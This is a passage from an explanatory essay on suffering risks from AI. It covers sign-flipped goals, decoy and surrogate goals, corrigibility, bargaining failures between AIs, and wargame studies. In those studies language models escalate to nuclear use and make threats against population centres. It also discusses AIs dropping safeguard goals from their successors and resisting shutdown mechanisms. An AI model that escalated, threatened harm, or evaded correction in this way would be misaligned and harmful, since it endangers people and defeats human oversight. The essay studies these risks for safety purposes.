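Gloor considers haste a more plausible danger than cruelty. The AI's makers might fix a definition of suffering before thinking about it enough, and leave out, for example, simple digital minds that resemble insects. An AI with unrelated goals would ignore such minds too, but an aligned AI might create more of them, because people enjoy having other minds around. It might simulate wild nature for its beauty, with the animal suffering that involves, or run games with characters sophisticated enough to feel pain.

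These futures would probably involve less intense suffering than SignFlip. Tomasik finds it hard to imagine most people wanting to create as much suffering as physics allows, because human brains are similar and basic instincts rule out the most extreme values. He is only partly reassured by this, since many believers have regarded eternal torture as a just punishment for unbelief. This kind of s-risk could also arise without any technical error for good engineering to prevent.

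### How much worse would near misses have to be?

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and peaks somewhere between. There would be almost no risk of a near miss if nobody did any alignment research, because AI would be nowhere near human values, and no risk if the research succeeded perfectly. The risk is highest somewhere in the middle, so more research raises or lowers it depending on which side of the peak we are on, and nobody knows which side that is.

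The curve leaves out every other source of suffering. Alignment could also prevent most of the suffering that an indifferent AI would cause through its workers and simulations. Gloor thinks the vast majority of flawed attempts at alignment would involve no more suffering than a typical misaligned AI, and some might involve less. Tomasik suggests the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid creating the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, whereas an indifferent AI would simulate them if that were useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience so badly that it created very few sentient minds.

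A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose alignment research lowers the chance of an indifferent AI by ten percentage points, raising the chance of a well-aligned AI by nine points and the chance of a near miss by one. Suppose also that an indifferent AI causes 1 unit of suffering, a well-aligned AI 0.1 units and an average near miss S units.

- Without the research, the ten points contribute 10 × 1 = 10.
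- With the research, they contribute 9 × 0.1 + 1 × S = 0.9 + S.

The research increases expected suffering only if S is greater than 9.1. If near misses are exactly as bad as indifferent AI, S is 1 and the research reduces the expected suffering from these ten points by 81%.

A very small number of extreme cases could reverse that result. Suppose a sign-reversed AI would cause a million times as much suffering as an indifferent one, while every other near miss would cause 1 unit. S would then exceed 9.1 if more than about one near miss in 120,000 involved a reversed sign. We have no way to measure a probability that small. People who think competent engineers would reduce it almost to nothing will see alignment research as a large benefit, but those who doubt this may worry about near misses even if they agree that nearly all of them would be no worse than ordinary misalignment.

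The answer also depends on one's values. Gloor thinks the trade-off is most likely favourable for people who care as much about achieving utopia as about preventing very bad futures. He finds it less clear for downside-focused views.

### Designs that stay far from the worst outcomes

People who worry about near misses need not oppose alignment research, because some kinds directly reduce this risk. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argues for "fail-safe" measures. Researchers would identify the futures they least want and find ways to steer AI away from them, instead of putting all their effort into one ideal future. Gloor later called this approach worst-case AI safety.

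The best-known design principle of this kind is from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He uses "hyperexistential risk" for any AI outcome worse than everyone dying quickly and the universe filling with paperclips. He argues that developers should keep an AI's design far from any design that could lead to such an outcome. An AI that maximises V breaks this rule because one small error turns it into an AI that maximises −V. Its knowledge of what people most fear could also help a hostile party make threats against it.

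AI designers may be able to stay well away from the very worst futures. An AI would have to single out those futures to bring them about, and most simple goals don't do that. Designers can't keep the same distance from ordinary extinction. Yudkowsky thinks that any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that could destroy it.

Designers could try to protect against a flipped goal with a decoy, but Yudkowsky explains why a simple one would fail. They could tell the AI that the worst possible event, far worse than any torment, is for a certain meaningless string of characters to appear on a piece of paper. If the sign of the goal then flipped, the AI would cover the universe with pieces of paper, which would be no worse than paperclips. However, a capable AI would realise that nobody would have any reason to produce this event if its own goal did not mention it, so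 it would leave the decoy out when it designed its successor, and the successor would have no protection. Yudkowsky sketches a repair that uses an event which would sometimes happen anyway, and which the AI would make only a small effort to prevent.

He prefers a deeper solution, in which early AI systems carry out limited tasks, contain no complete description of human values, and avoid large effects that their operators have not approved. If such a system learned from examples, people could give "everyone is dead" and "worse than death" the same label. In the table of futures above, torment would then score 0, the same as an empty universe. Reversing the sign would leave torment and the empty universe tied for first, so the AI would have no particular reason to choose torment.

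Language models make this principle harder to apply because they learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of cruelty. Developers can hardly keep that knowledge out of the system, so they would have to keep it out of the system's goals. Yudkowsky himself warns that even careful labelling might leave simple errors that direct the AI towards the worst outcomes.

Another safeguard is corrigibility, which means that an AI does not resist when people try to change it or switch it off. Gloor argues that this would give people more time to notice a flawed goal before it did permanent damage. After the GPT-2 bug, OpenAI similarly suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any labeller stop the training as soon as the text turned foul. With a powerful AI, the hard part would be keeping it from interfering with such a mechanism.

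Gloor also favours AI that does what a human overseer would approve of after thinking for a very long time. Another of his proposals is to start with an AI that has little impact on the world beyond making it more stable and preventing arms races. This AI would not need a full account of human values, and it would give people time to work out what they want from its successors.

These safeguards protect better against error and haste than against cruelty, because a corrigible AI would also accept correction from a cruel owner.

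Gloor expected researchers with other moral views to support many of the same measures, because a flawed AI that people can correct is better for almost everyone. He expected this agreement to last at least as long as researchers did not feel strong pressure from the belief that superintelligence was near. He judged alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views if researchers pay little attention to the worst cases, and strongly positive if they take great care to avoid them. The Center on Long-Term Risk is more cautious and considers alignment work unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks.

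## How can conflict cause suffering worse than extinction?

An AI that does exactly what its makers want may still have to deal with AIs that serve somebody else. If powerful AIs cannot agree on who gets what, they could cause far more suffering than a war that killed everyone, even if they all dislike suffering. The suffering from such a war would end when everyone was dead, but AIs fighting over many stars could keep creating new victims for as long as the conflict lasted.

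Some of this suffering would be a by-product. AIs at war would need worker programs and simulations like those described earlier, and a side that feared defeat would be reluctant to give up even a little efficiency to make them painless. Neither side would want the suffering, so both would welcome a way of fighting that avoided it and was just as efficient.

Threats are different because the harm is deliberate. One side threatens to do something terrible unless the other gives way, and carries out the threat when the other refuses. It may do so because it committed itself in advance, or because it wants others to believe its next threat.

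An agent might also want the harm for its own sake, out of spite or revenge. Few people want to increase suffering indiscriminately, but the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that many think people who break basic moral rules deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. Hostility towards outsiders could strengthen this view, and in a war each side usually sees its enemy as both an outsider and a criminal.

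### Why a threat can target compassion

A threat works only if its target cares about the outcome. Threatening to torture simulated people would not work on the theorem-proving AI, because it would not mind. An enemy would have to threaten its computers or its proofs. Enemies of an AI that cares about suffering could also create suffering minds on their own hardware, in whatever form that AI would find worst. This might take far fewer resources than attacking a well-defended rival.

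Greater compassion could therefore reduce some s-risks but increase others. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann writes that a narrow circle of moral concern makes accidental and natural s-risks more likely, but adds in a footnote that wider compassion might increase deliberate ones.

A threat causes this suffering when the target refuses to give in and the threatener carries it out. Suppose, as an invented example, that a threatener would gain 30 if the target gave in and lose 5 by carrying out the threat. If p is the chance that the target gives in, the threatener gains on average by making the threat when 30p is greater than 5(1 − p), or when p is above about 14%. At p = 20%, the threatener would make the threat and carry it out four times out of five. The victims' suffering affects this calculation only if it changes p. A threatener who does not care about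 the victims has no reason to moderate the threat, and may have a reason to make it worse.

A policy of never giving in can deter a threat only if the threatener knows about it beforehand. It would then know that p was zero, and would expect to lose 5 with no chance of gain. But a compassionate AI might struggle to convince anyone that it would let vast numbers of beings suffer rather than give up some territory.

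### How uncertainty about strength leads to war

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some peaceful settlement to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on cooperation, conflict and transformative AI is about similar failures between AI systems. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on Fearon's answers, beginning with private information, which is anything one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not.

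A small model shows how this can cause a war. Two AIs, A and B, want a prize worth 100, such as control of a star system. Each would lose 10 in a war, whoever wins. B knows whether it is weak or strong, but A does not. A weak B would win a war with probability 0.5, and a strong B with probability 0.8. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

- A weak B expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from war, so it accepts 40.
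- A strong B expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, so it accepts nothing below 70.

A can offer 70, which B accepts in either case, and keep 30. Or it can offer 40. A weak B accepts this and leaves A with 60, but a strong B fights, and A then expects only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. If q is the chance that B is weak, the low offer is worth

60q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 50q

This is more than 30 when q exceeds 0.4. At q = 0.5 the low offer is worth 35, so A makes it and accepts an even chance of war. If B is strong, A expects 10 and B 70, although a division of 25 and 75 would have been better for both.

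B cannot prevent the war just by claiming to be strong, because a weak B would make the same claim in the hope of getting 70. If a strong B could prove its strength, A could offer it 70 and offer a weak B 40. There would then be no war, and at q = 0.5 A's expected payoff would rise from 35 to 45.

AIs might be able to provide such proof by letting others inspect copies of them. But an inspection could also reveal a weakness that the other side could exploit. Clifton suggests that both sides could make copies that inspect each other and report only what the sides need to reach a bargain.

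If war would also cause H units of suffering to beings that neither side cares about, A's offers are still worth 30 and 10 + 50q to A, and B still accepts 40 or 70. A therefore gambles on war in the same cases as before, however large H is. If H is a billion and q is 0.5, A accepts an expected 500 million units of suffering for an expected gain of 5.

Even slight concern for the victims would change this. If A gave each unit of suffering one fifty-millionth of the weight it gives a unit of its own losses, a billion units would count as an extra loss of 20. The low offer would then be worth 70q − 10, and A would make it only when q exceeded about 0.57. If B cared this much and A did not, the threshold would also rise to 0.57, but B would accept 20 or 50 instead of 40 or 70. B's compassion would make war less likely, but A could exploit it to keep 20 more of the prize.

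### When promises don't hold

Two AIs could know everything about each other's strength and still fight if they could not make binding promises. Suppose A and B are dividing resources worth 100. B is weak now but will be strong next year, and could then renegotiate any agreement. If A waits, B will take 70 and leave A with 30. If A attacks now, each can expect to get 40. Both would do better than that if B took only 55 next year and left A with 45. But B would have no reason to keep a promise to do so once it was strong, so A attacks.

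*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this kind of model to conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence, and argues that both problems would be especially likely. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or interpret how they work, and humans and AIs may analyse the same information differently. The two sides would also struggle to make credible bargains, particularly if power shifted between them.

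Advanced AIs might be much better than humans at keeping promises to each other. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which two AIs jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But he gives several reasons why this may not prevent every war. Early AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could design such a successor. An AI that spent time making itself easier to inspect might fall dangerously far behind its rivals. And learning how willing a very complex civilisation was to fight might require computationally demanding simulations of it, which might also contain minds that suffer.

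### Commitments made too early

The ability to make binding commitments can itself cause a war. In the earlier case, both sides know that B is weak, so war is worth 40 to each. Now suppose each side can secretly commit to demanding either 55 or 45 before they negotiate. If one demands 55 and the other 45, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 45, they split evenly and get 50 each. If both demand 55, they go to war.

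Let p be the chance that the other side insists on 55.

- Insisting on 55 is worth 55(1 − p) + 40p = 55 − 15p.
- Demanding 45 is worth 50(1 − p) + 45p = 50 − 5p.

The tougher demand is better when p is below 0.5. If each side thinks the other will probably be modest, both insist on 55 and go to war, though either would have given way to avoid it. If the side that chose second could see the other's commitment, it would settle for 45. Both sides would then have a reason to commit first, perhaps before thinking carefully about the consequences.

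Better ways to prove one's intentions would not fully solve this problem, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Clifton also warns that more credible commitments could encourage agents to commit more often to carrying out threats, which could increase the total losses from conflict.

### How spite makes agreement harder

So far each side has cared only about its own share or, in one case, about bystanders. A spiteful side also gets some satisfaction from the other's losses, which makes war more attractive to it because war harms the enemy too.

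When B is weak, both sides prefer peace as long as A gets between 40 and 60. If each side values the other's loss half as much as its own gain, that range shrinks to between about 47 and 53. If each values them equally, an exactly even split is the only division that neither side considers worse than war. Clifton describes a similar problem with unforgiving agents, which would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept anything less than their preferred settlement.

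He thinks agents that lose nothing by going to war are unlikely, but milder versions of these preferences could arise during training. If developers select the AI that performs best relative to its opponents, an AI can do well by giving up some of its own score to lower its opponents' scores by more. An AI that learns from human behaviour might also copy people's biases in disputes, including biases those people would reject on reflection.

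In most of these cases, both sides would gain from a better agreement. A purely spiteful agent is harder to deal with because it wants the suffering it causes.

### Do language models escalate?

Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises, and the results depend heavily on the simulation's rules. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five models, including GPT-4, controlled fictional states that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear strikes.

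In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

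At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. Threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe a response. In one game, Gemini threatened to attack the other state's population centres, which its opponent presumably cared about, unless that state stopped all its operations.

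GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline. In games with a deadline, it won 75% of the time and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice through attacks by GPT-5.2 and once through an attack by Gemini. According to the paper's main text, random accidents built into the game turned GPT-5.2's less extreme choices into full-scale attacks, but some of the footnotes describe those attacks as its own choice.

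The rules probably explain part of this aggression. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and territory usually decided the winner. Civilian deaths did not count. A model that made a concession would therefore normally fall further behind. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be statistically confident in every finding, and that the effect of deadlines is hard to separate from that of the scenarios that contained them. He also expected newer models to replace these three soon, and they have.

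Models looked more restrained in a larger test that had no winner. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, about half of which concerned crisis escalation. The models recommended one action from a short list. In their answers on escalation, they recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended a nuclear threat 8–22% of the time, depending on the model.

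The answers were often unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. The answers also depended on which state the model was advising. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though the researchers note that some such differences may be strategically appropriate. Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what diplomats do, such as private signalling or conditional offers.

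The language a model uses can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models that they were advising a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese, while GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in both. When the country was already winning and did not need to launch, Claude was given the same English prompt with different instructions about which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

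| Test | What the models did | Result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Played 21 games as rival leaders | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games | Rules reward the side that escalates further |
| Jensen and colleagues | Chose from a list of actions in 76 escalation scenarios | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers | Single questions with no opponent |
| Touchent | Made the last move in a board game | From almost no launches to launches in every run, depending on model, scenario and language | A launch always guarantees victory |

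These percentages were measured on particular models under particular rules, so we cannot infer from them how likely a war between future AIs is. They show that a model can be cautious in one setting and aggressive in another, so a developer could not rely on a reassuring result from a single test. None of the tests gave a model the chance to threaten suffering on an astronomical scale.

### Surrogate goals

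A surrogate goal is meant to make failed threats harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a business dispute. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market.

Before any threat arrives, Bob could instruct his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on those advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to work, but Bob loses nothing if his agent refuses and she burns the money.

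| | Bob's agent gives in | Bob's agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens hostile advertisements | Bob leaves the market | Alice spends $100 and Bob's business suffers |
| Alice threatens to burn money | Bob leaves the market | Alice loses $100 and Bob loses nothing |

An AI that cared about suffering could have a similar surrogate. Clifton's example is an AI that responds to a threat to simulate clouds exactly as it would to a threat against what its overseer really values. If the AI refused to give in, the other side would simulate clouds, and nobody would suffer.

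The agent has to respond to both threats in the same way. If Bob's agent laughed off the burning of money, Alice would go back to the advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could manage this, using 101 scenarios that each contained an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat of equal cost to the threatener. They tried four methods:

- They explained the surrogate goal in the prompt.
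- They fine-tuned the model to respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- They split the task into three separate prompts, in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat and then responded to the translation.
- They used the same three steps, but first fine-tuned the model to translate better.

The three-step method keeps the final decision separate from any mention of surrogate goals, because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less willing to give in, which would defeat the purpose. Fine-tuning and the three-step method matched the model's ordinary responses about equally well, and both did much better than a simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects on other tasks, while fine-tuning and simple prompting sometimes changed the models' behaviour in strongly undesirable ways.

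This is encouraging evidence that developers can give a language model a surrogate goal, at least when its only choices are to give in or refuse. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a much older model than those in the crisis simulations. The tests measured how models respond to threats the researchers had written, so they did not show that a real opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and choose to threaten it.

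Alice has to believe that Bob's agent really cares about burned money. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both are equally easy for her and equally effective. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of advertisements. But if Alice were incompetent and ignored the surrogate, this change could affect how his agent responded to a threat that really would harm him.

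Surrogate goals also do nothing about harm that is a by-product of fighting, and little about spite, because an enemy who enjoyed the suffering would not be satisfied with a harmless substitute. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI with a simple decoy goal may leave it out of its successor. This could happen to a surrogate goal too, but an AI that expects threats has a reason to keep a goal that makes them less harmful.

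### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. To propose one, you would normally have to know how the dispute would otherwise end. A safe one leaves nobody worse off however it would have ended, so Bob does not need to predict whether Alice will make a threat or whether his agent will give in.

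Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea for people who delegate a decision to representatives, such as AI agents. These people can change their representatives' instructions, including which outcomes to pursue. To show that the change is safe, Oesterheld and Conitzer have to assume that the representatives will play the game under the new instructions in a way that corresponds to how they would have played it under the original ones. This assumption generalizes the requirement that Bob's agent treat both threats alike.

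DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé use a broader definition in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), where players act through computer programs. A safe Pareto improvement is a function f that maps p, the pair of programs the players would otherwise use, to a pair f(p). For every p, each player must do at least as well under f(p) as under p.

Such functions can be built through a procedure called renegotiation. The programs first work out what they would have done by default. If that would be wasteful for both, they switch to an outcome that is at least as good for each. In the example of early commitments, two programs that both demanded 55 would go to war, with an expected payoff of 40 each. With a renegotiation clause, they could detect the coming war and split the prize evenly instead.

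A safety-net clause can make people bargain more aggressively. If the clause turns two tough demands into an even split, insisting on 55 is always better than demanding 45, because it yields 55 against a modest opponent and 50 against a tough one. This does no harm if every opponent has the same clause, but against a tough opponent without one, insisting on 55 leads to a war that a modest demand would have avoided. The formal guarantee compares outcomes for a given pair of programs, so by itself it does not cover players who choose more aggressive programs because the clause exists. A more cautious clause could give each side less than half when both are tough, so that a tough demand still had some downside.

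The players also need a way to check each other's commitments. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld study commitments that others can verify after the fact, which may be easier than proving in advance what an AI will do. Their assumptions about how representatives play are essentially the same as Oesterheld and Conitzer's.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, ask whether work like this is needed, since capable AIs might find such solutions themselves. The strongest reason to start early is that an AI could make a disastrous commitment before thinking of a better way to bargain. Clifton therefore hopes to give the first aligned AIs and their overseers bargaining habits good enough to avoid locking in catastrophic commitments.

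### Would space settlement lead to endless war?

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in "Space colonization and suffering risks" (2018) that settling space would probably lead to conflicts nobody could resolve. As people spread out, their descendants would evolve or redesign themselves into many species with different values. The distances would be too great for one government to keep the peace. Each civilization would fear weapons powerful enough to destroy it, and deterrence would be unreliable, so striking first could seem safest. Torres concluded that people should delay space colonization.

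The bargaining models support parts of this argument. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a civilisation could not know how much stronger its rivals had become. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that if space settlement begins before people have reflected carefully on their values, distance could severely limit their descendants' ability to coordinate against s-risks.

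The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in 2019 that Torres's picture of a war of all against all was unpersuasive. He worried more that such arguments would delay or prevent human flourishing in space. A more specific objection is that distance might favour the defender. Baumann points out that civilisations in different galaxies might find it hard to attack each other. If an attack would take millions of years and probably fail, there would be much less reason to strike first.

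Another reply, from *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, is that powerful agents with conflicting goals tend to settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference, an argument based partly on examples in nature. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that war is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about suffering, because two civilisations could leave each other alone while both mistreated the minds inside their borders. The comparison with nature is also limited, because animals cannot create billions of new victims to put pressure on a rival.

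Descendants might also drift apart less than Torres expects. A civilisation that agreed on its basic values before it expanded could send out AIs built to preserve them. Locking in those values could prevent later wars, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them.

Baumann thinks strong defences may be an even bigger concern for s-risks than strong weapons, because nobody could stop or deter a well-defended civilisation from causing suffering in its own territory. Such a civilisation could also make threats without invading anyone, by creating victims at home and demanding concessions from a compassionate neighbour in return for stopping. Surrogate goals might make such threats less harmful, but only if the threatening civilisation could verify the true goals of its neighbour's AIs across thousands of light years.

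## Which causes raise several of these risks at once?

The same cause can make both extinction and s-risks more likely, even when one would prevent the other. For example, a virus that killed every human would stop humans from ever causing astronomical suffering. Smoking similarly raises a person's risk of dying of lung cancer and their risk of dying of a heart attack, even though dying of one prevents dying of the other.

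### A cooperative world and a hostile one

Suppose the coming century is equally likely to go one of two ways. In a cooperative world, rival powers mostly keep their agreements, and there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of an s-risk outcome. In a hostile world, the chances are 20% and 6%. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that extinction leaves no successor. Averaged over the two worlds, the chance of extinction is 12.5% and the chance of an s-risk outcome is 3.5%.

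Suppose better vaccines halve the chance of extinction in each world without changing how survivors behave. Without the vaccines, 80 of 100 futures in the hostile world avoid extinction, and 6 of those 80, or 7.5%, lead to an s-risk outcome. With the vaccines, 90 futures avoid extinction, and 7.5% of 90 is 6.75. In the cooperative world, the number of s-risk outcomes per 100 futures rises only from 1 to 1.03. The average chance of an s-risk outcome rises to about 3.9%, almost entirely because the hostile world survives more often.

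Diplomacy might instead cut the chance of a hostile world from 50% to 40%. Both risks would then fall.

| Change | Extinction | S-risk outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Halve extinction in each world | 6.25% | 3.9% |
| Cut the chance of a hostile world to 40% | 11% | 3.0% |
| Both | 5.5% | 3.3% |

The vaccines reduce extinction risk far more, so someone who cared only about extinction would choose them if they had to choose. With the vaccines in place, total s-risk drops below its original 3.5% only if the chance of a hostile world falls below about 43%.

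Hostility raises both risks in this example because it makes the survivors' future worse as well as killing more people. Let e be the chance of extinction and c the chance that survivors end up in an s-risk outcome. The overall chance of an s-risk outcome is then

(1 − e) × c

In the cooperative world, c is 1/95, or about 1.05%. If hostility raised e to 20% and left c unchanged, the chance of an s-risk outcome would fall from 1% to 0.84%. Hostility raises both risks only if c rises above 1.25%, and in the example it rises to 7.5%.

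The strength of the case for preventing hostility depends on the assumption about successors. The case would be stronger if misaligned AI caused some of the extra extinctions in the hostile world and then settled space, because those futures could contain astronomical suffering too.

### Baumann's four risk factors

In a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann asked which conditions would make s-risks in general more likely or more severe, because he considered particular scenarios too speculative. The risk factors he named were advanced technology, a lack of efforts to prevent s-risks, inadequate security and polarised values.

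A civilisation could hardly cause astronomical suffering without advanced technology. Technology can also raise or lower the risk of extinction, since it produces weapons that could kill everyone but could also spread people over so many planets that no single disaster would reach them all. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a few black balls are technologies that make mass destruction easy. Baumann suggests that other technologies could make mass suffering easy, such as simulations detailed enough to contain minds.

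The order in which technologies are invented matters a great deal for extinction risk. A vaccine could save everyone from an engineered virus, but only if it came first. Baumann thinks order matters less for s-risks, because a civilisation that lasts long enough will eventually have every possible technology, and the outcome depends on how it uses them. This oversimplifies a little, because the first powerful AI might lock in its goals, and what people had learned about digital minds by then could matter a lot.

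Baumann thinks people could avert most s-risks if they wanted to, so he counts a lack of effort as a risk factor. People might not notice the danger in time, they might be too busy competing, or they might not care. Humanity usually deals with problems as they arise, but some s-risks may be impossible to stop once the suffering has begun. Extinction also has to be prevented in advance, but powerful people have a selfish reason to prevent it, because they would die too. An s-risk might harm only animals or computer programs, so indifference is a more serious problem for s-risks than for extinction.

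Ideas can also be risk factors. Knutsson discusses the philosopher John Leslie's list of ideas that might make extinction more likely, including negative utilitarianism and the view that justice demands revenge. Knutsson thinks that a desire for revenge plausibly raises s-risks too, but that negative utilitarianism does not seem to. For s-risks, he suggests adding ideas that Leslie had no reason to include, such as the belief that humanity has a cosmic purpose to settle the universe. That belief would probably make extinction less likely, because it would give people another reason to keep humanity going.

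A civilisation with inadequate security cannot stop people who want to do harm. A small group might release an engineered virus, or someone with enough computing power might torture digital minds. Bostrom believes that humanity is already in this position and needs effective global governance, including policing that stops attacks before they happen. Baumann adds that it is unclear whether or how anyone could police a society full of autonomous AI agents.

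Stronger defences against invasion, by contrast, could lower e and raise c. When weapons favour the attacker, each side may be tempted to strike first, which could lead to extinction. Strong defences reduce that temptation, but they also protect anyone who causes suffering within their own territory. In Baumann's rough history, a Stone Age band could ambush the neighbouring tribe, whereas an army had to besiege a medieval castle for a long time. The castle's defences also made it harder for outsiders to help prisoners in its dungeon.

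A central authority that policed every territory might help the prisoner, but whoever ran it would have more power than any lord. Its value depends on who controls it, and Baumann's framework does not settle how people should choose.

His remaining factor is polarisation. Baumann worries about factions that have little in common and no wish to understand each other. Very different values cause little trouble if people tolerate one another. A dominant faction might refuse even easy measures to prevent suffering because its opponents had asked for them, and conflicts would be more likely to escalate. Widely divergent values also make it more likely that someone will want to hurt others out of hatred or revenge. Polarisation could cause extinction by making nuclear war more likely, so of the four factors it most resembles the hostile world.

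Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because a society that otherwise works well can partly make up for one failure. For example, if few people care about suffering but the political system produces fair compromises, those few might still obtain protections that are easy to provide, much as slaughterhouses can stun animals before killing them. If values are polarised, a basic rule against deliberately harming others might still prevent the worst outcomes.

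To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of four favourable conditions independently stops half of the possible disasters. With all four in place, one disaster in 16 gets through. With one missing, one in eight does, and with all four missing, every disaster does. The worst case is then eight times as bad as the case with one condition missing, twice what simple addition would suggest. Restoring one condition also helps most in the worst case, where it stops half of all disasters. But this may also be hardest there, because polarisation and competition tend to reinforce each other.

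### Malevolent leaders

Some people want power and don't mind hurting others, or even enjoy it. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) calls people "malevolent" if they score very high on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Its main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and he repeatedly watched a film of the hangings.

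Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders worsen broad risk factors, and they describe the evidence as fairly weak. Extremist ideology or political instability might explain most of the harm done under malevolent leaders, and historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did terrible things. But some rulers of fairly autocratic states, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, adopted relatively beneficial policies, so character plausibly makes some difference. One study also found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force.

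These traits could affect the risks of extinction and astronomical suffering differently. Psychopathy is associated with extreme risk-taking, so a psychopathic leader might cause extinction by gambling in a nuclear crisis or ignoring warning signs in an AI project. Sadism would do more to raise the risk of astronomical suffering, and a sadist has a reason to keep victims alive. A willingness to make threats raises both risks, because a threat can start a war or be carried out.

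Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are probably callous and manipulative but not impulsive, even though standard tests for psychopathy count impulsiveness as a symptom. Such people rarely end up in prison or a psychologist's office, so researchers seldom study them. They are less likely to destroy themselves by accident. A patient tyrant might therefore pose less risk of extinction than a reckless one, but have a better chance of holding power long enough to cause astronomical suffering.

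### Dictatorships that never end

Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime, the terror in the Soviet Union eased after Stalin died, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989 when the Romanian army stopped protecting him. Advanced technology could remove all three of these limits on tyranny. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI workers could replace disloyal soldiers, and mind uploading might keep a dictator alive. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AI and an uploaded mind, ruling first the Earth and eventually the observable universe.

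The philosopher William MacAskill was inclined to think that the rise of fascism and Stalinism mattered more in the twentieth century than the invention of nuclear weapons. He reasoned that an ideology only has to last until some event locks it in permanently, and AI could make such an event more likely.

Once secure, a global dictatorship could reduce the risk of extinction, because it would have no rival to fight a nuclear war with and could watch every laboratory that might build a dangerous virus. In the two-world example, 87.5% of futures avoid extinction and 4% of those lead to an s-risk outcome, which gives a total s-risk of 3.5%. If a dictatorship cut the chance of extinction from 12.5% to 5%, that total would rise unless the dictatorship also brought the 4% below about 3.7%. To do that, it would have to treat sentient beings slightly better than the average surviving civilisation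 does, and a regime run by a sadist would probably treat them far worse.

If a global dictatorship stayed on Earth, its cruelty would be an existential catastrophe but usually not an s-risk. Trying to establish one could also cause extinction, since nuclear powers might fight rather than accept a single ruler.

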